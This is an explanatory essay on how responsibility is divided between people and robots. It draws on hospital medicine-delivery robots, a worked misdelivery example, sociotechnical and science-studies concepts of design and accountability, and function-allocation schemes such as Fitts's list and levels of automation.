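# How Responsibility Is Divided Between Humans and Robots, by Design and in Use

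## What responsibility means when people and robots work together

A robot that works among people rarely does the whole job. Different people build it, adapt it to the building, load it, watch it, collect what it delivers and deal with situations it cannot handle. Dividing responsibility means deciding who or what does each part of the work, and who must answer for a bad result. Engineers decide much of this before the robot starts, through its locks, screens and alarms, and managers and lawyers add procedures and contracts. The people who work beside the robot then change some of these arrangements. Engineers, organisation scholars, philosophers and lawyers all deal with this subject, and they use the word "responsibility" for several different things.

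### A robot that carries medicines

Hospital delivery robots make a good example because their task is simple but involves many people. Dartmouth Health's *Robots deployed at Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center will provide faster, safer delivery* reports that a New Hampshire hospital acquired three robots to take medicines from its pharmacy to a new building some distance away. Only designated staff in designated places can open the drawers, and the robots carry no controlled substances. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at a hospital in Qingdao, China. Pharmacy staff put infusion bags into a robot's locked boxes and enter the destination on its screen, and only staff of the right department can open each box. Delivery errors were almost four-fifths lower in the three months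 after the change than in the three months before. But the hospital introduced automatic labelling and better barcode software at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the fall is due to the robots.

Such robots are past the trial stage. Moxi, made by the American firm Diligent Robotics, had reportedly completed more than 1.25 million deliveries in over 25 hospitals by 2025, according to *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics*.

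A composite of these deployments has seven parties:

| Party | Part in the delivery |
|---|---|
| Maker | Designs the robot and its software, and sends updates after the sale |
| Integrator | Maps the building and connects the robot to lifts and doors |
| Hospital manager | Decides which wards the robot serves, what it may carry and who may open it |
| Pharmacist | Checks the medicines, loads the drawers and enters the destination |
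| Nurse | Opens the drawer with a staff badge and gives the medicine to the patient |
| Remote support | Responds to alerts from a distant control centre and adjusts routes |
| Passer-by | Shares the corridor, with no training and no contract |

One firm can have several of these roles. Aethon makes the robots at Dartmouth, but it also maps customers' buildings, connects the robots to the lifts and runs a 24-hour command centre, as *It's more than a delivery robot*, published by Aethon, explains.

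### Robots and the systems they join

The international standards body ISO (2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. Autonomy means the ability to perform intended tasks based on the machine's current state and sensor readings, without human intervention. The definition requires only a degree of autonomy, so a machine that needs frequent help still counts. ISO also defines an operator as the person designated to "start, monitor and stop the intended operation". Nobody in the hospital quite fits that description, because the pharmacist starts the robot, remote support monitors it, and whoever is nearest may have to stop it.

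Because the work is spread over many hands, we need to look at the whole arrangement of people, machines, rules and organisations, which produce a result only by working together. Researchers call this a socio-technical system. The idea came out of coal mining. Eric Trist, a researcher at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published the founding study in 1951. According to Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, it compared older "hand-got" mining, in which small teams dug coal from short faces, with mechanised work along one very long face. The small teams had run the entire cycle of work themselves, but under the mechanised "longwall" method each man had a single task and supervisors took over coordination.

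In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) traced the research to Bamforth's return to his old colliery in South Yorkshire, where miners on a new seam, the Haighmoor, had combined machinery with older ways of working. Their groups swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. Absenteeism was low, against an industry average of 20%, accidents were few and output was high. Trist concluded that the machinery had not dictated how the men divided the work. This is a founder's recollection after three decades, and the comparison was not clean, because improved roof control had made a shorter face possible on that seam. Even so, the miners had proposed the staffing arrangements themselves, which matters a good deal for robots.

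Trist considered hospitals inherently socio-technical. A hospital contains a hybrid human-robot system once people and at least one robot share a task there. *Agency in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zafari and Koeszegi, 2022) distinguishes collaboration, in which all parties work on the entire task together, from cooperation, in which each handles a part. Medicine delivery is mostly cooperation. The pharmacist loads the medicine, the robot carries it and the nurse unloads it, so a lot depends on the handovers.

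### One misdelivered drug

Suppose the pharmacist loads an antibiotic for a patient on ward 4 and enters the right destination. A visitor has pushed an empty bed across the corridor, blocking the robot, so a remote technician sends the robot by another route that stops at ward 5 first. A nurse on ward 5 is expecting an antibiotic. The nurse's badge opens the drawer because the manager had extended badge access months earlier so that staff could cover both wards. The nurse takes the bag and starts the drip without checking the label against the wristband of the patient, who is allergic to the drug.

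In *Models for Responsibility Assignment*, Sommerville distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. Causal responsibility belongs to the person or component that makes something happen or prevents it. Consequential responsibility belongs to the person, role or organisation that gets the blame or credit for the result. A machine can hold causal responsibility but not consequential responsibility.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, recommend a fairly exact test for causal responsibility, taken from legal theory. A cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the hospital, that set includes the stop at ward 5, the badge that opened the drawer, the missing label check and the allergy. If any one of these had been absent, the patient would not have been harmed. The robot, the technician, the manager and the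 nurse are therefore all causes, as are the visitor who moved the bed and the pharmacist, who made no mistake. The test is deliberately broad and does not rank causes by importance. It helps an investigator who wants to prevent the next error, but it cannot settle who should answer for this one.

Consequential responsibility is usually much narrower. Suppose the hospital's rule is that the pharmacist answers for every medicine until a nurse signs for it. When the robot arrived, it took over carrying the medicines, but the pharmacist still answered for them. Sommerville regards this separation as common, because the holder of a consequential responsibility may assign the causal part to somebody or something else. By default, whoever answers for the goal also answers when the process fails. Whether that person deserves blame depends on whether they did all that one might expect of them. If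 they followed the procedure, the blame may belong to whoever designed or authorised it, which in this case suggests the manager who made the decision about badges.

### Before and after the error

Even before the robot reached the ward, the nurse had a duty to check the label. Porter and colleagues, who build on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, call this role-responsibility, meaning the tasks and the moral or legal duties that come with a position. These duties apply before anything happens, while answerability arises only once there is something to explain. A nurse who skips the check when the bag is the right one has therefore failed in a duty but has no injury to answer for.

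Sommerville uses the word "causal" differently from Porter and colleagues. In Sommerville's sense, a janitor who must check the doors every two hours holds a causal responsibility before anything has happened. Porter and colleagues would call that a task and keep "causal" for whatever brought an event about. On their account, a robot can have tasks but not duties, because it cannot choose to act otherwise.

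Duties can also be unfair. Porter and colleagues propose that a fair duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and compatible with their other duties. The nurse's duty to check labels probably meets these conditions on an ordinary day. It seems less fair if the hospital also expects the nurse to empty the drawer within seconds so that the robot can keep to its timetable.

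Moral responsibility and legal liability for past conduct have different requirements. According to Porter and colleagues, moral blame requires that a person caused the outcome voluntarily, could have foreseen it, and fell short of a duty or of the care people owe one another. Negligence, which they describe as central to tort law (the law of civil wrongs) in common-law countries, requires a legal duty of care, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and harm of the kind the duty covers. If the nurse notices the wrong label at the bedside, nobody is injured, so there is no negligence claim, but ward staff could still fairly complain to the technician who changed the order of stops without telling anyone.

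A party can also be liable without being to blame. Under vicarious liability, an employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself. Porter and colleagues list causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability, while *What's my role?* (2024), which applies the same classification to safety-critical systems, allows that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the cause. Both can be right if the first rule is about the wrong itself and the second is about who pays for it. For example, a nurse's breach must have caused the harm, but the hospital pays because it employs the nurse.

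### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of moral responsibility share a few conditions for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three: the person helped cause the outcome and had some control over it, was able to know and consider the consequences, and was free to act otherwise. The first and third both concern what the person could do, so the conditions mostly reduce to control and knowledge.

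The visitor who moved the bed controlled it but had no idea that a robot's route depended on it, so blaming the visitor would be absurd. The pharmacist had no control once the robot left. The remote technician controlled the route, but may have seen only a map of stops, which did not show the drawers' contents or the badge rule. The manager's case is less clear. The manager may not have known that wider badge access removed the last physical barrier between a medicine and the wrong ward. But the knowledge condition also covers what a person could reasonably have foreseen, and asking the integrator one question might have been enough to find out. The nurse could have read the label and knew why labels matter, so the nurse is the easiest person to blame, but may not be the only one who deserves it.

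Zafari and Koeszegi cite a stricter condition for people who work with machines. Users can be accountable only if they understand, predict and influence the work process. Understanding and prediction are forms of knowledge, and influence is a form of control. Few nurses could predict a robot's stops after its route changed.

Design can unintentionally weaken both conditions. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses that contributed to three deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one operator testified that the machine produced many cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patient safety. The operator had got used to ignoring them and so missed an overdose, even though the information was nominally available. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any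 single person, because software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of earlier reports had all contributed. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of many hands.

### Why a duty needs authority

Sommerville argues that whenever someone is said to be responsible for something, there is an authority that can judge whether they met that responsibility. The authority may be a manager, an organisation or, after a serious accident, a court. It also decides who takes over when whoever was assigned the task cannot do it.

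Problems arise when one person has a duty and someone else has the power needed to fulfil it. Sommerville's example is a manager who must cut a department's costs while head office makes all the staffing decisions. A hospital equivalent is a pharmacist who answers for every delivery but may not take an urgent drug off the robot and hand it to a porter. The pharmacist can foresee the delay but cannot prevent it. Such a duty fails the control condition from the start, so blaming the person later would be unfair, however clearly the hospital had written the duty down.

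Authorities can also conflict. In another of Sommerville's examples, nurses must update patient records for a records manager but report to a nursing manager whose concerns are clinical, so the records are poorly kept. A delivery robot could create the same problem if the pharmacy wants a nurse to confirm each delivery immediately while the nurse's manager wants the nurse to stay with a patient.

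### Design time and operation

Designers can build a division of responsibility into the machine. With one robot in the review *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, the nurse checks the medicine and confirms on a tablet that it is the right one. This step assigns the nurse a task and may also leave a record that an authority can consult later. In the misdelivery case, it might have prompted the nurse to read the label, or the nurse might have started dismissing it out of habit, as operators did with the Therac-25's messages.

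Other parts of the division are deliberately left open. In Aethon's *TUG autonomous mobile robot is mentioned in RIA article*, the firm's marketing head explains that building every possible recovery into a robot would make it too expensive and complicated, so the firm's own staff handle the unusual cases. By the company's count, they resolve more than 97% of alerts remotely. For the rest, they can send a hospital employee to move the bed or the robot. That employee then has a new task, given by a company that does not employ them, that may not be in any job description. The remote staff can also change routes for a whole fleet, and the maker can load new software, long after the hospital wrote its procedures. A robot's maker may also be bought by another company, as Diligent was in January 2026 by Serve Robotics, a developer of sidewalk delivery robots, according to The Robot Report.

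Sommerville expects people to renegotiate their responsibilities once a system is running, because workloads shift, staff leave and new tasks emerge. People can often rearrange causal responsibilities among themselves, as when two nurses agree that whoever is free will empty the drawer. Changing consequential responsibility is harder because it requires approval from management and, in regulated settings, perhaps from an outside body. Because the work can change hands quickly without this approval, a hospital's official division of responsibility may, after a year on the wards, be a better guide to who will be blamed than to who does what.

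The original design still matters. A lock that opens only for the right ward works regardless of what the staff agree among themselves, at least until a manager changes the badge settings. Some parts of a division of responsibility are evidently harder to change than others, and people may have good reasons for changing them, as the Haighmoor miners did. How far a division made at design time can hold in use remains an open question.

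## How design builds the interface between people and robots

Whoever designed the badge lock on a delivery robot's drawer had to assume that the person in front of it would be a member of ward staff with a badge, a free hand and some idea of which bag to take. Designers make many such guesses, mostly about people they will never meet, and build them into the interface. Here, "interface" means everything through which people and a robot affect each other's work, including screens, buttons, locks, alarms and even tape on the floor.

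From the late 1980s, sociologists and anthropologists studied how these guesses get into machines. Their main concepts (configuring the user, the script, delegation and configuration) overlap a good deal but imply different views of how much a designer can settle in advance.

### Configuring the user

The sociologist Steve Woolgar observed a company as it developed a new range of microcomputers. In his chapter in Law's *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991), he describes the development work as configuring the user, which means defining who users are and setting limits on what they are likely to do. Engineers, salespeople, technical support, purchasing staff and lawyers at the company each had their own incomplete picture of the users, and all of these pictures influenced the machine.

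Woolgar paid special attention to usability trials, in which people tried to set up and use the computer while staff looked on. When someone got stuck, the staff had to decide whether the machine, the instructions or the person was at fault. In effect they were also testing whether the person behaved like a proper user. The computer's case marked a similar boundary between staff and customers, because staff opened it freely while labels warned customers not to. Woolgar compared the machine to a text. Readers can interpret a text for themselves, but its writers organise it to make some interpretations much easier than others.

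This comparison may overstate designers' power. *Reconfiguring the user*, a study of a software method that involves users throughout development, found that designers configure users, but that users and the designers' own organisation also configure the designers. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams treat Woolgar's paper as a prime example of why their field needs to think harder about method, and they want a series of linked studies instead of single "snapshots". This seems right, because a researcher who watches only the trials learns what staff expect of users but little about what customers do later.

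### The script and the electrician

Madeleine Akrich, a French sociologist, studied what happens to devices after they are sold. In a 1992 essay, Akrich used the word "script" for the actions and abilities that a device presupposes in its users. The term compares the device to a film script, which sets out who does what and where before any actor arrives.

Akrich's main example was a solar lighting kit, with a panel, a battery and a lamp, for places without mains electricity. The designers wanted a kit that untrained people could not damage, so they fixed the length of the wires, chose non-standard plugs and sealed the battery. As a result, the owners could not lengthen a wire to suit their room or buy a replacement plug nearby, and a local electrician could do little to help them.

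A control unit also switched off the current whenever the battery ran low, because draining the battery would shorten its life. Households then lost power in the evening and rang the electrician, who eventually got tired of the calls and wired a fused bypass around the unit. People could then restore the power themselves and wait until the next day to call.

The designers had given a control unit the job of protecting the battery because they did not trust households to do it, and the electrician's bypass gave that job back to the households. If a battery then failed early, the designers could fairly blame the bypass, and the electrician could fairly blame a design that left families without light. Akrich's method is to compare the user the designers imagined with the people who actually use the device, which requires studying both.

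### Delegating a duty to a door

Bruno Latour, a colleague of Akrich's in Paris, used the example of a door that people often leave open, which lets the room get cold. The owner can put up a notice or pay a porter, who may be bored or absent. The owner can also fit a hydraulic closer, which stores some of the energy from each push and uses it to shut the door gently. Latour used the term delegation for giving a device work that people would otherwise have a duty to do. The device keeps working even when everyone has forgotten about it. In the terms of Porter and colleagues, the closer has only a task, and the owner still has the duty to keep the room warm.

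People have to push the door hard enough to load the piston, which small children, frail people and anyone carrying boxes may not manage. Latour uses the word "prescription" for what a device requires of people in this way.

Latour's own chapter in Law's collection adds the case of a hotel manager who wants guests to leave their keys at the desk. Requests and notices persuade some guests. When the manager attaches a heavy weight to each key, most of the others hand theirs in to get the lump out of their pocket. The manager doesn't need them to accept any duty to return the keys.

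A badge lock also works whether or not staff are conscientious. But once they trust it, they may put less effort into the label check it partly replaced. A manager who later loosens its settings may then remove more protection than the lock alone provided.

### Suchman's photocopier and the idea of a cut

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist, joined Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, in 1979. As she recalls in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the company was selling a large photocopier with the promise that users need only press a green button, but customers complained that it was too complicated. Suchman had one installed at the centre and filmed colleagues trying to use it. Even these scientists and engineers struggled, because they were unfamiliar with the machine rather than because they lacked technical sophistication. Suchman concluded that no instructions could spare people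 the work of making sense of it.

Suchman's colleagues built a computerised help system to coach users. Its program compared a model of the user's plan with what happened, but it could register only actions that changed the machine's state, such as pressing a button. It could not detect a frown or a question to a colleague. Suchman describes the films as an uncontrolled laboratory study of people following instructions, which differs from ordinary office work. Robots still share the help system's limitation. A delivery robot can record that a nurse's badge opened the drawer, but not whether the nurse read the label.

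In later work, Suchman stopped taking the two sides of the interface for granted. *Agencies in Technology Design* borrows an idea from the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad. On Barad's reading of quantum physics, the experimental set-up creates the border between an object and the instrument that observes it. Barad calls this border a cut, and a different set-up would put it elsewhere. In Suchman's account, particular arrangements of work similarly mark people and machines off from each other and give each their abilities. Configuration, in this sense, is the way design fixes what counts as the person, what counts as the machine, and what each can do.

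Suchman, for example, cites Dawn Goodwin's research on anaesthesia, which followed how the work of keeping a patient alive passes gradually from the patient's own body to staff, machines and routines, and later back again. During the operation, staff and machines do things the patient's body normally does, so the boundary of "the patient" moves.

The line between humans and machines is still real. Barad thinks people need boundaries to make sense of anything. But people draw this one from particular positions rather than finding it in nature, and it has consequences, so "accountability is mandatory", in a phrase of Barad's that Suchman quotes.

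In the misdelivery case, a remote technician changed the route. A brochure may describe an autonomous robot with a support service, which puts the technician outside the machine. The same facts would also fit a delivery service that people and software run together from a distance. If the hospital's accident form then has one box for "robot" and another for "ward staff", there may be no place for the technician. On Suchman's account, whoever wrote the brochure or designed the form has made a cut and should be able to explain it.

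### How much design can settle

| Concept | What design fixes | What it leaves to use |
|---|---|---|
| Configuring the user (Woolgar) | Who the user is supposed to be and what that person is likely to do | How people interpret the machine, within fairly narrow limits |
| Script (Akrich) | The actions and abilities that the device presupposes | Whether people follow the script, adapt it or get round it |
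| Delegation (Latour) | Which job the device takes over and what effort it requires in return | Whether people maintain the device, put up with it or disable it |
| Configuration (Suchman) | A first line between person and machine, with abilities on each side | Redrawing the line, which goes on in daily work |

The differences matter most when somebody changes a robot after delivery, as the hospital manager did by extending badge access. Under Akrich's concept, this change looks like the electrician's bypass, a local repair to a script that did not suit its users. In Latour's terms, the manager took back part of a job that the hospital had delegated to the lock, while in Suchman's view the manager was doing design work.

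Suchman's description probably fits best, because the change determined who could open the drawer as much as anything the maker did. Her description also matches research she cites on keyhole surgery, where the surgeon works from a camera image. Margunn Aanestad found that nurses and others had to keep rearranging the equipment and their own work around it. She called this "design in configuration", although hardly anyone regarded the nurses as designers. But if design never ends, as this concept implies, it is hard to say what the maker must answer for on the day of sale. Akrich's script is better here, because it keeps attention on the maker's original assumptions.

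### Making people, rooms and robots fit

In *Interfacing RobotCare*, a doctoral dissertation in Munich, Lipp (2019) studied the constant work of maintaining the line between person and machine in European projects on robots for older people. Lipp calls this work interfacing, which means making people, rooms and robots fit one another. The study combines three cases: European funding policy, a robotics research project and a hospital procurement.

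In June 2015, in an assisted-living apartment in Scandinavia where nobody lived, a robot was supposed to fetch a bottle of water from the living-room table. It missed and knocked the bottle over. The professor in charge, whom Lipp calls Francis, stood the bottle up and pushed it into the gripper. The robot missed a second time and drew back its arm as if it had the bottle, so Francis handed it over. The team had already removed carpets, tidied up and put plastic bags over their feet to keep dirt out of the robot's wheels. The test users were middle-aged, because a user had to be fairly fit for the robot to assist them.

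Francis had a part in fetching the bottle. The choice of users also matters. If a robot works only with fit people and bare floors, its script presupposes both, and a care home that buys it will have to provide them or do without its help.

In October 2018, a geriatric physician at a hospital near Barcelona compared two machines for routine assessments of older patients. One was a large mobile robot with a head and eyes, and the other was a box with a camera and a tablet. The physician preferred the box because it was simpler and cheaper. When Lipp asked the participants whether the box was a robot, they gave conflicting answers. What counted as the machine was still undecided at that stage, and the hospital's budget was one factor in the decision.

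People can also adjust the idea of care to suit robots. Maibaum, Bischof and colleagues (2021), in *A critique of robotics in health care*, argue that European policy and robotics research treat care as a set of separable tasks, each of which a specialised robot could perform. They trace this approach to the robotics pioneer Joseph Engelberger, who in 1989 listed jobs such as preparing food and making conversation. Separable tasks are easy to assign, but a carer who brings a glass of water may also notice that the resident has stopped eating. If the list mentions only the water, nobody is responsible any longer for noticing such changes.

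### The people behind an autonomous robot

For *Accomplishing Robotic Autonomy*, Xu and Hauser (2024) followed similar work for a year in an engineering laboratory at a large university in the south-west of North America. They made 45 visits of two to five hours each and interviewed seven key members of two projects, which had 16 roboticists in all. One project was a humanoid robot they call Dra, and the other was BBot, a chair-like robot for moving hospital patients.

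On one visit the team was testing new code meant to let Dra pick up a hammer-like object and put it in a box. The task required a stable stance, which the code did not provide, so one roboticist stood with his feet on Dra's heels. Another kept one hand on the robot and the other on the switch of a tether that hung from the ceiling. Dra could not reach far, so the team marked the floor and the table with bright tape to show where everything had to go. The tape let anyone on the team set up the scene so that the robot could do its job.

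A later video showed Dra cooking instant noodles and serving them to a member of the team. The roboticists had opened the packet beforehand and replaced the seasoning sachet with a plastic bottle that the gripper could hold. They kept the cables, the tether and the person controlling the robot through a virtual-reality headset out of the picture. The title called the video a teleoperation demo and a caption gave the speed-up of two to four times, so attentive viewers were warned, but the robot was alone in the frame for most of the video. If it had spilled hot noodles on the colleague, an investigator would have needed to start with the person in the headset.

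Xu and Hauser conclude that people and robots achieve autonomy together, through constant repair, protection and adjustment. They compare this work to nursing and regard the roboticists' withdrawal from view as part of the care. Other researchers have described similar scenes as staging. The evidence is not enough to decide between these readings, because Xu and Hauser deliberately took a friendly stance towards the people they studied and say that they did not fully examine the power relations in the laboratory. Members of the BBot project expected the robot to save nurses time, but no nurse was directly involved in the project.

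### What a construction robot let its users decide

Designers can look for these hidden dependencies before they build. Ron, Leder and colleagues taught a method for doing so at a four-day workshop in Barcelona, described in *Designing for diversity* (2025). The work is part of a University of Stuttgart project that promises, on its page *Towards Human-Robot Co-Agency*, automation that ensures workers' agency. The 17 participants were students, however, so the workshop can show what an interface made possible but not what building workers would do with it.

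The students first built a small timber tower with a robot arm that could not sense them. The arm placed a block, waited five seconds for the person to add one, and carried on. Ron and colleagues had programmed it to make mistakes, such as misplacing a block or failing to grip it, so the students had to correct the tower at the robot's pace. Four groups then designed interfaces that would give the person some influence:

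- BlabberBot accepted spoken commands such as "start", "stop" and "your turn", and talked back.
- Being Humane used hand gestures to start and stop the arm and to open or close its gripper. A camera slowed the arm when a person came near.
- Hey Jarvis, Let's Collaborate! checked each block with a camera and told the person when to correct one.
- Robot of Babel recognised several spoken languages and responded to them with different movements, such as a nod for English.

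In all four, the arm followed a path that software computed from the tower's design. Users could mostly decide when the arm moved, and in one case when it gripped, but they could not use the interface to change what it was building.

The software also determined how much a command counted. In normal operation several "core behaviours" each propose a movement, for example towards the next point on the path or back inside a safe boundary. The program multiplies each proposal by a weight and adds them up:

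movement = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here each v is a proposed movement and each w is its weight. A designer can connect a user's command to this sum in two ways. A "static" command suspends the core behaviours and takes over completely, while a "dynamic" command just adds a term to the sum. BlabberBot's "stop" was static, so the arm halted. Its "help" was meant to send the arm to a safe position and sounds as much like an order as "stop" does, but it was dynamic, so other behaviours could still affect the movement.

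Background noise also caused trouble. Ron and colleagues observed that when the person testing BlabberBot could not hear the robot properly, responsibility for the breakdown fell back on the human. Testing was limited. One outside student tested BlabberBot, two volunteers tested Being Humane, and nobody tested the other two designs. Ron and colleagues also scored the designs on criteria from feminist research on technology, but these scores are a rough guide at best, since Being Humane gets one point out of four for participation in the text and three in the table.

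*Sensor-Driven Human–Robot Collaboration for Timber Assembly* (2025), a later study by the same group at ICD, University of Stuttgart, compared different amounts of user control. Twenty-one participants, some of them professionals, built a small timber structure in three modes, a simple version of what engineers call levels of automation. They found gesture control the most usable and the least demanding. They were fastest when the robot relied on its own sensing, with a median time of 6.02 minutes. A combined mode, meant to offer the advantages of both, took a median of 10.15 minutes and required more mental effort because people had to coordinate two overlapping ways of controlling the robot. Some of the professionals' times are missing, so the figures represent academics better. Even so, the results suggest that adding ways to intervene can leave a person with less practical control.

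In *Exploring the Use of Augmented Reality for Multi-human-robot Collaboration with Industry Users*, Yang, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025) had ten carpenters work in pairs with a heavy industrial robot to build a two-by-three-metre timber panel. A headset let the carpenters control the robot's tasks and motions without programming. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that unequal roles within the pairs influenced the work. An interface may therefore have to divide authority between two workers as well as between a worker and a robot.

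### Does treating people and things alike hide responsibility?

Latour, Michel Callon and John Law developed actor-network theory, which describes the contributions of people and things in the same terms. But if a nurse, a lock and a timetable all "act", the nurse's decision can look like one more mechanism. The company that sold the lock can also be overlooked among dozens of other actors, which might help it avoid responsibility.

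Symmetry does not help with consequential responsibility. A hospital that has only a symmetrical description of how the wrong drip came about still does not know who must answer for it. A defender could reply that symmetry is only a rule for describing how a result came about, and it does work that way for causal responsibility.

Suchman accepts part of the symmetry, agreeing that the ability to act depends on relations between people and things. A surgeon, for example, cannot see without the camera and the staff who set it up. But Suchman also insists on the differences between people and things, and expects people to answer for the arrangements they help to make. *Located accountabilities in technology production* (Suchman, 2002) criticises "design from nowhere", in which anonymous designers deliver solutions to anonymous users and nobody can locate responsibility for the result. Suchman's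 alternative, located accountability, draws on the feminist theorist Donna Haraway. Designers acknowledge that they see the work from one position and find out what others see from theirs. Because every designer has only partial knowledge, it does not excuse them from answering for what they build.

Located accountability seems to conflict with the control condition for blame, because Suchman says that designers' control over technology is illusory and that, in a sense, no one person is responsible for the outcome of such collective work. The conflict mostly disappears if located accountability is a kind of role-responsibility, in which designers have a duty to find out how people will use a device and respond to what they learn. A designer can fail in that duty without controlling the outcome. Whether the designer also deserves blame for a particular injury is a separate question, which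 Suchman does not settle.

Suchman's own work at a large law firm shows how demanding the duty can be. Lawyers there said the staff who coded case documents for a database did mindless work. Suchman and colleagues found that the coding required interpretation and judgement, and they began designing software with the staff's supervisor to remove some of the tedium. The firm's director of technology then told them that management was considering sending the work to the Philippines, and asked them not to tell the supervisor. They kept the secret, but they went through their progress report with the supervisor before presenting it, and stressed the judgement that the firm would lose. The staff kept their place for the time being, after making cost savings of their own. Located accountability implies that the researchers had to answer to the supervisor for their silence, but it leaves open whether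 they should have broken it.

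## How tasks are divided between a person and a robot

Before a designer can design a badge lock or a stop command, someone has to decide which tasks go to the person and which to the robot. Engineers call this decision function allocation. The main methods grew out of air traffic control and the remote control of vehicles, decades before hospitals bought delivery robots. They differ in how finely they divide the work and in whether the division can change once the work has started.

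### Fitts's list

In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) drew up a research plan for American air traffic control. They thought that any decision to build equipment depended on first settling what people and machines should each do, and they discussed this in a section headed "Division of Responsibility Between Men and Machines". Their answer included a list of 11 abilities, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in full in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

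According to this list, people were better at six things: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at five: responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once.

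On a literal reading, designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. The robot would carry bags along the same corridor all day, which is repetitive, and a person would handle getting past an abandoned bed, which takes improvisation. The nurse's label check is harder to assign, because the answer depends on how someone described the function. If it means comparing a code on the bag with a code on a wristband, it is routine and a scanner should do it, but if it also means noticing that the drug makes no sense for this patient, it requires judgement.

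The psychologist James Reason made a related objection in 1987, arguing that a machine should do any task engineers can describe exactly, and that only a flexible human can do the rest. The list would then sort tasks mainly by how well engineers understand them. De Winter and Dodou reply that the 1951 group explicitly recognised abilities that nobody could describe in mechanical terms. It did, but it was describing 1951, and it warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. De Winter and Dodou also accept that some of the 11 statements may no longer hold, since computers have learned to generalise from examples. Fitts was harsher, calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

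De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a rough theory of what people automate, rather than a procedure for designers. People usually do hand over a job when a machine clearly does it better, so this defence seems fair. But a hospital choosing what to automate wants to know what it should hand over, and the list leaves out cost, safety, job satisfaction and everything that happens between tasks.

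### Ten levels and four stages

Fitts's list gives each function wholly to one side. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten arrangements that run from fully manual to fully automatic. In the later version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, published, they run roughly as follows:

1. The person decides and does everything without help.
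2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and then informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
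10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

The difference between level 5 and level 6 matters a good deal for responsibility. Suppose the delivery robot's software had proposed the detour past ward 5. At level 5 the robot waits until the remote technician approves. At level 6 it takes the detour unless the technician objects in time, so a technician who is busy with another robot has in effect agreed to it. The software does the same calculation at both levels, but the technician contributes to the misdelivery by approving the detour at level 5 and by not objecting at level 6, perhaps without having seen the proposal.

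A single number also can't show that a machine gathers information very well but leaves every decision to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split a function into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting) and gave each stage its own level. The table applies their scheme to the robot's trip to the ward, before and after it meets the bed. The levels are rough estimates for the composite hospital.

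| Stage | Clear corridor | Bed in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: sensors register walls, people and the robot's position | Medium: sensors register an obstacle, and the technician looks at the alert and the map |
| Analysing it | High: software works out whether the path is free | Low: the technician works out whether the obstacle will move |
| Deciding | Medium: the pharmacist chooses the ward and software chooses the path | Low: the technician chooses a new route and order of stops |
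| Acting | High: the robot drives | High: the robot drives |

The robot does the driving in both columns, so someone standing in the corridor would see no difference except a pause. In the first three stages, however, a person several miles away now helps to gather the information and has taken over the analysis and the choice of route. The table covers only the trip. At the bedside, the nurse reads the label, compares it with the wristband, decides and starts the drip, so the level of automation there is low at all four stages. Calling the whole delivery "highly automated" would be misleading, because that describes the driving and not the bedside check that could have protected the patient.

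Construction robots show the same mixture. In *Designing Workplace Robots*, Wu and colleagues sort construction machines into those that augment a worker and those that replace one, and link the two groups to how much autonomy the machine has. A bricklaying robot called SAM counts as augmenting workers because people keep overall control. A machine that prints floor layouts counts as replacing them, but people still intervene in safety-critical situations, so somebody has to be available even on a site with "full" automation.

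### Who takes over at the limits

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the best-known scale of this kind. Its six levels of driving automation run from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the automation can drive under any conditions. The scale is easiest to understand by asking who performs the fallback, meaning the response when the automation fails or reaches its limits.

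At Levels 0 to 2 of driving automation, the human driver must watch the road throughout. A Level 2 car can steer and control its speed, but the driver has to correct it when necessary. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the person may stop watching but must take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system also drives only under certain conditions, but if it can't continue, it makes the car safe itself, for example by pulling over and stopping. A Level 5 system isn't restricted to certain conditions.

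The important boundary is therefore between Levels 3 and 4. Below Level 4, safety depends on a person who may have had nothing to do for an hour. Fitts and colleagues had already urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over in a breakdown, and the foreword to their report raised the idea of having machines do the monitoring instead. A Level 2 car gives the driver the job of monitoring and taking over, and the evidence on how well people take over is not encouraging.

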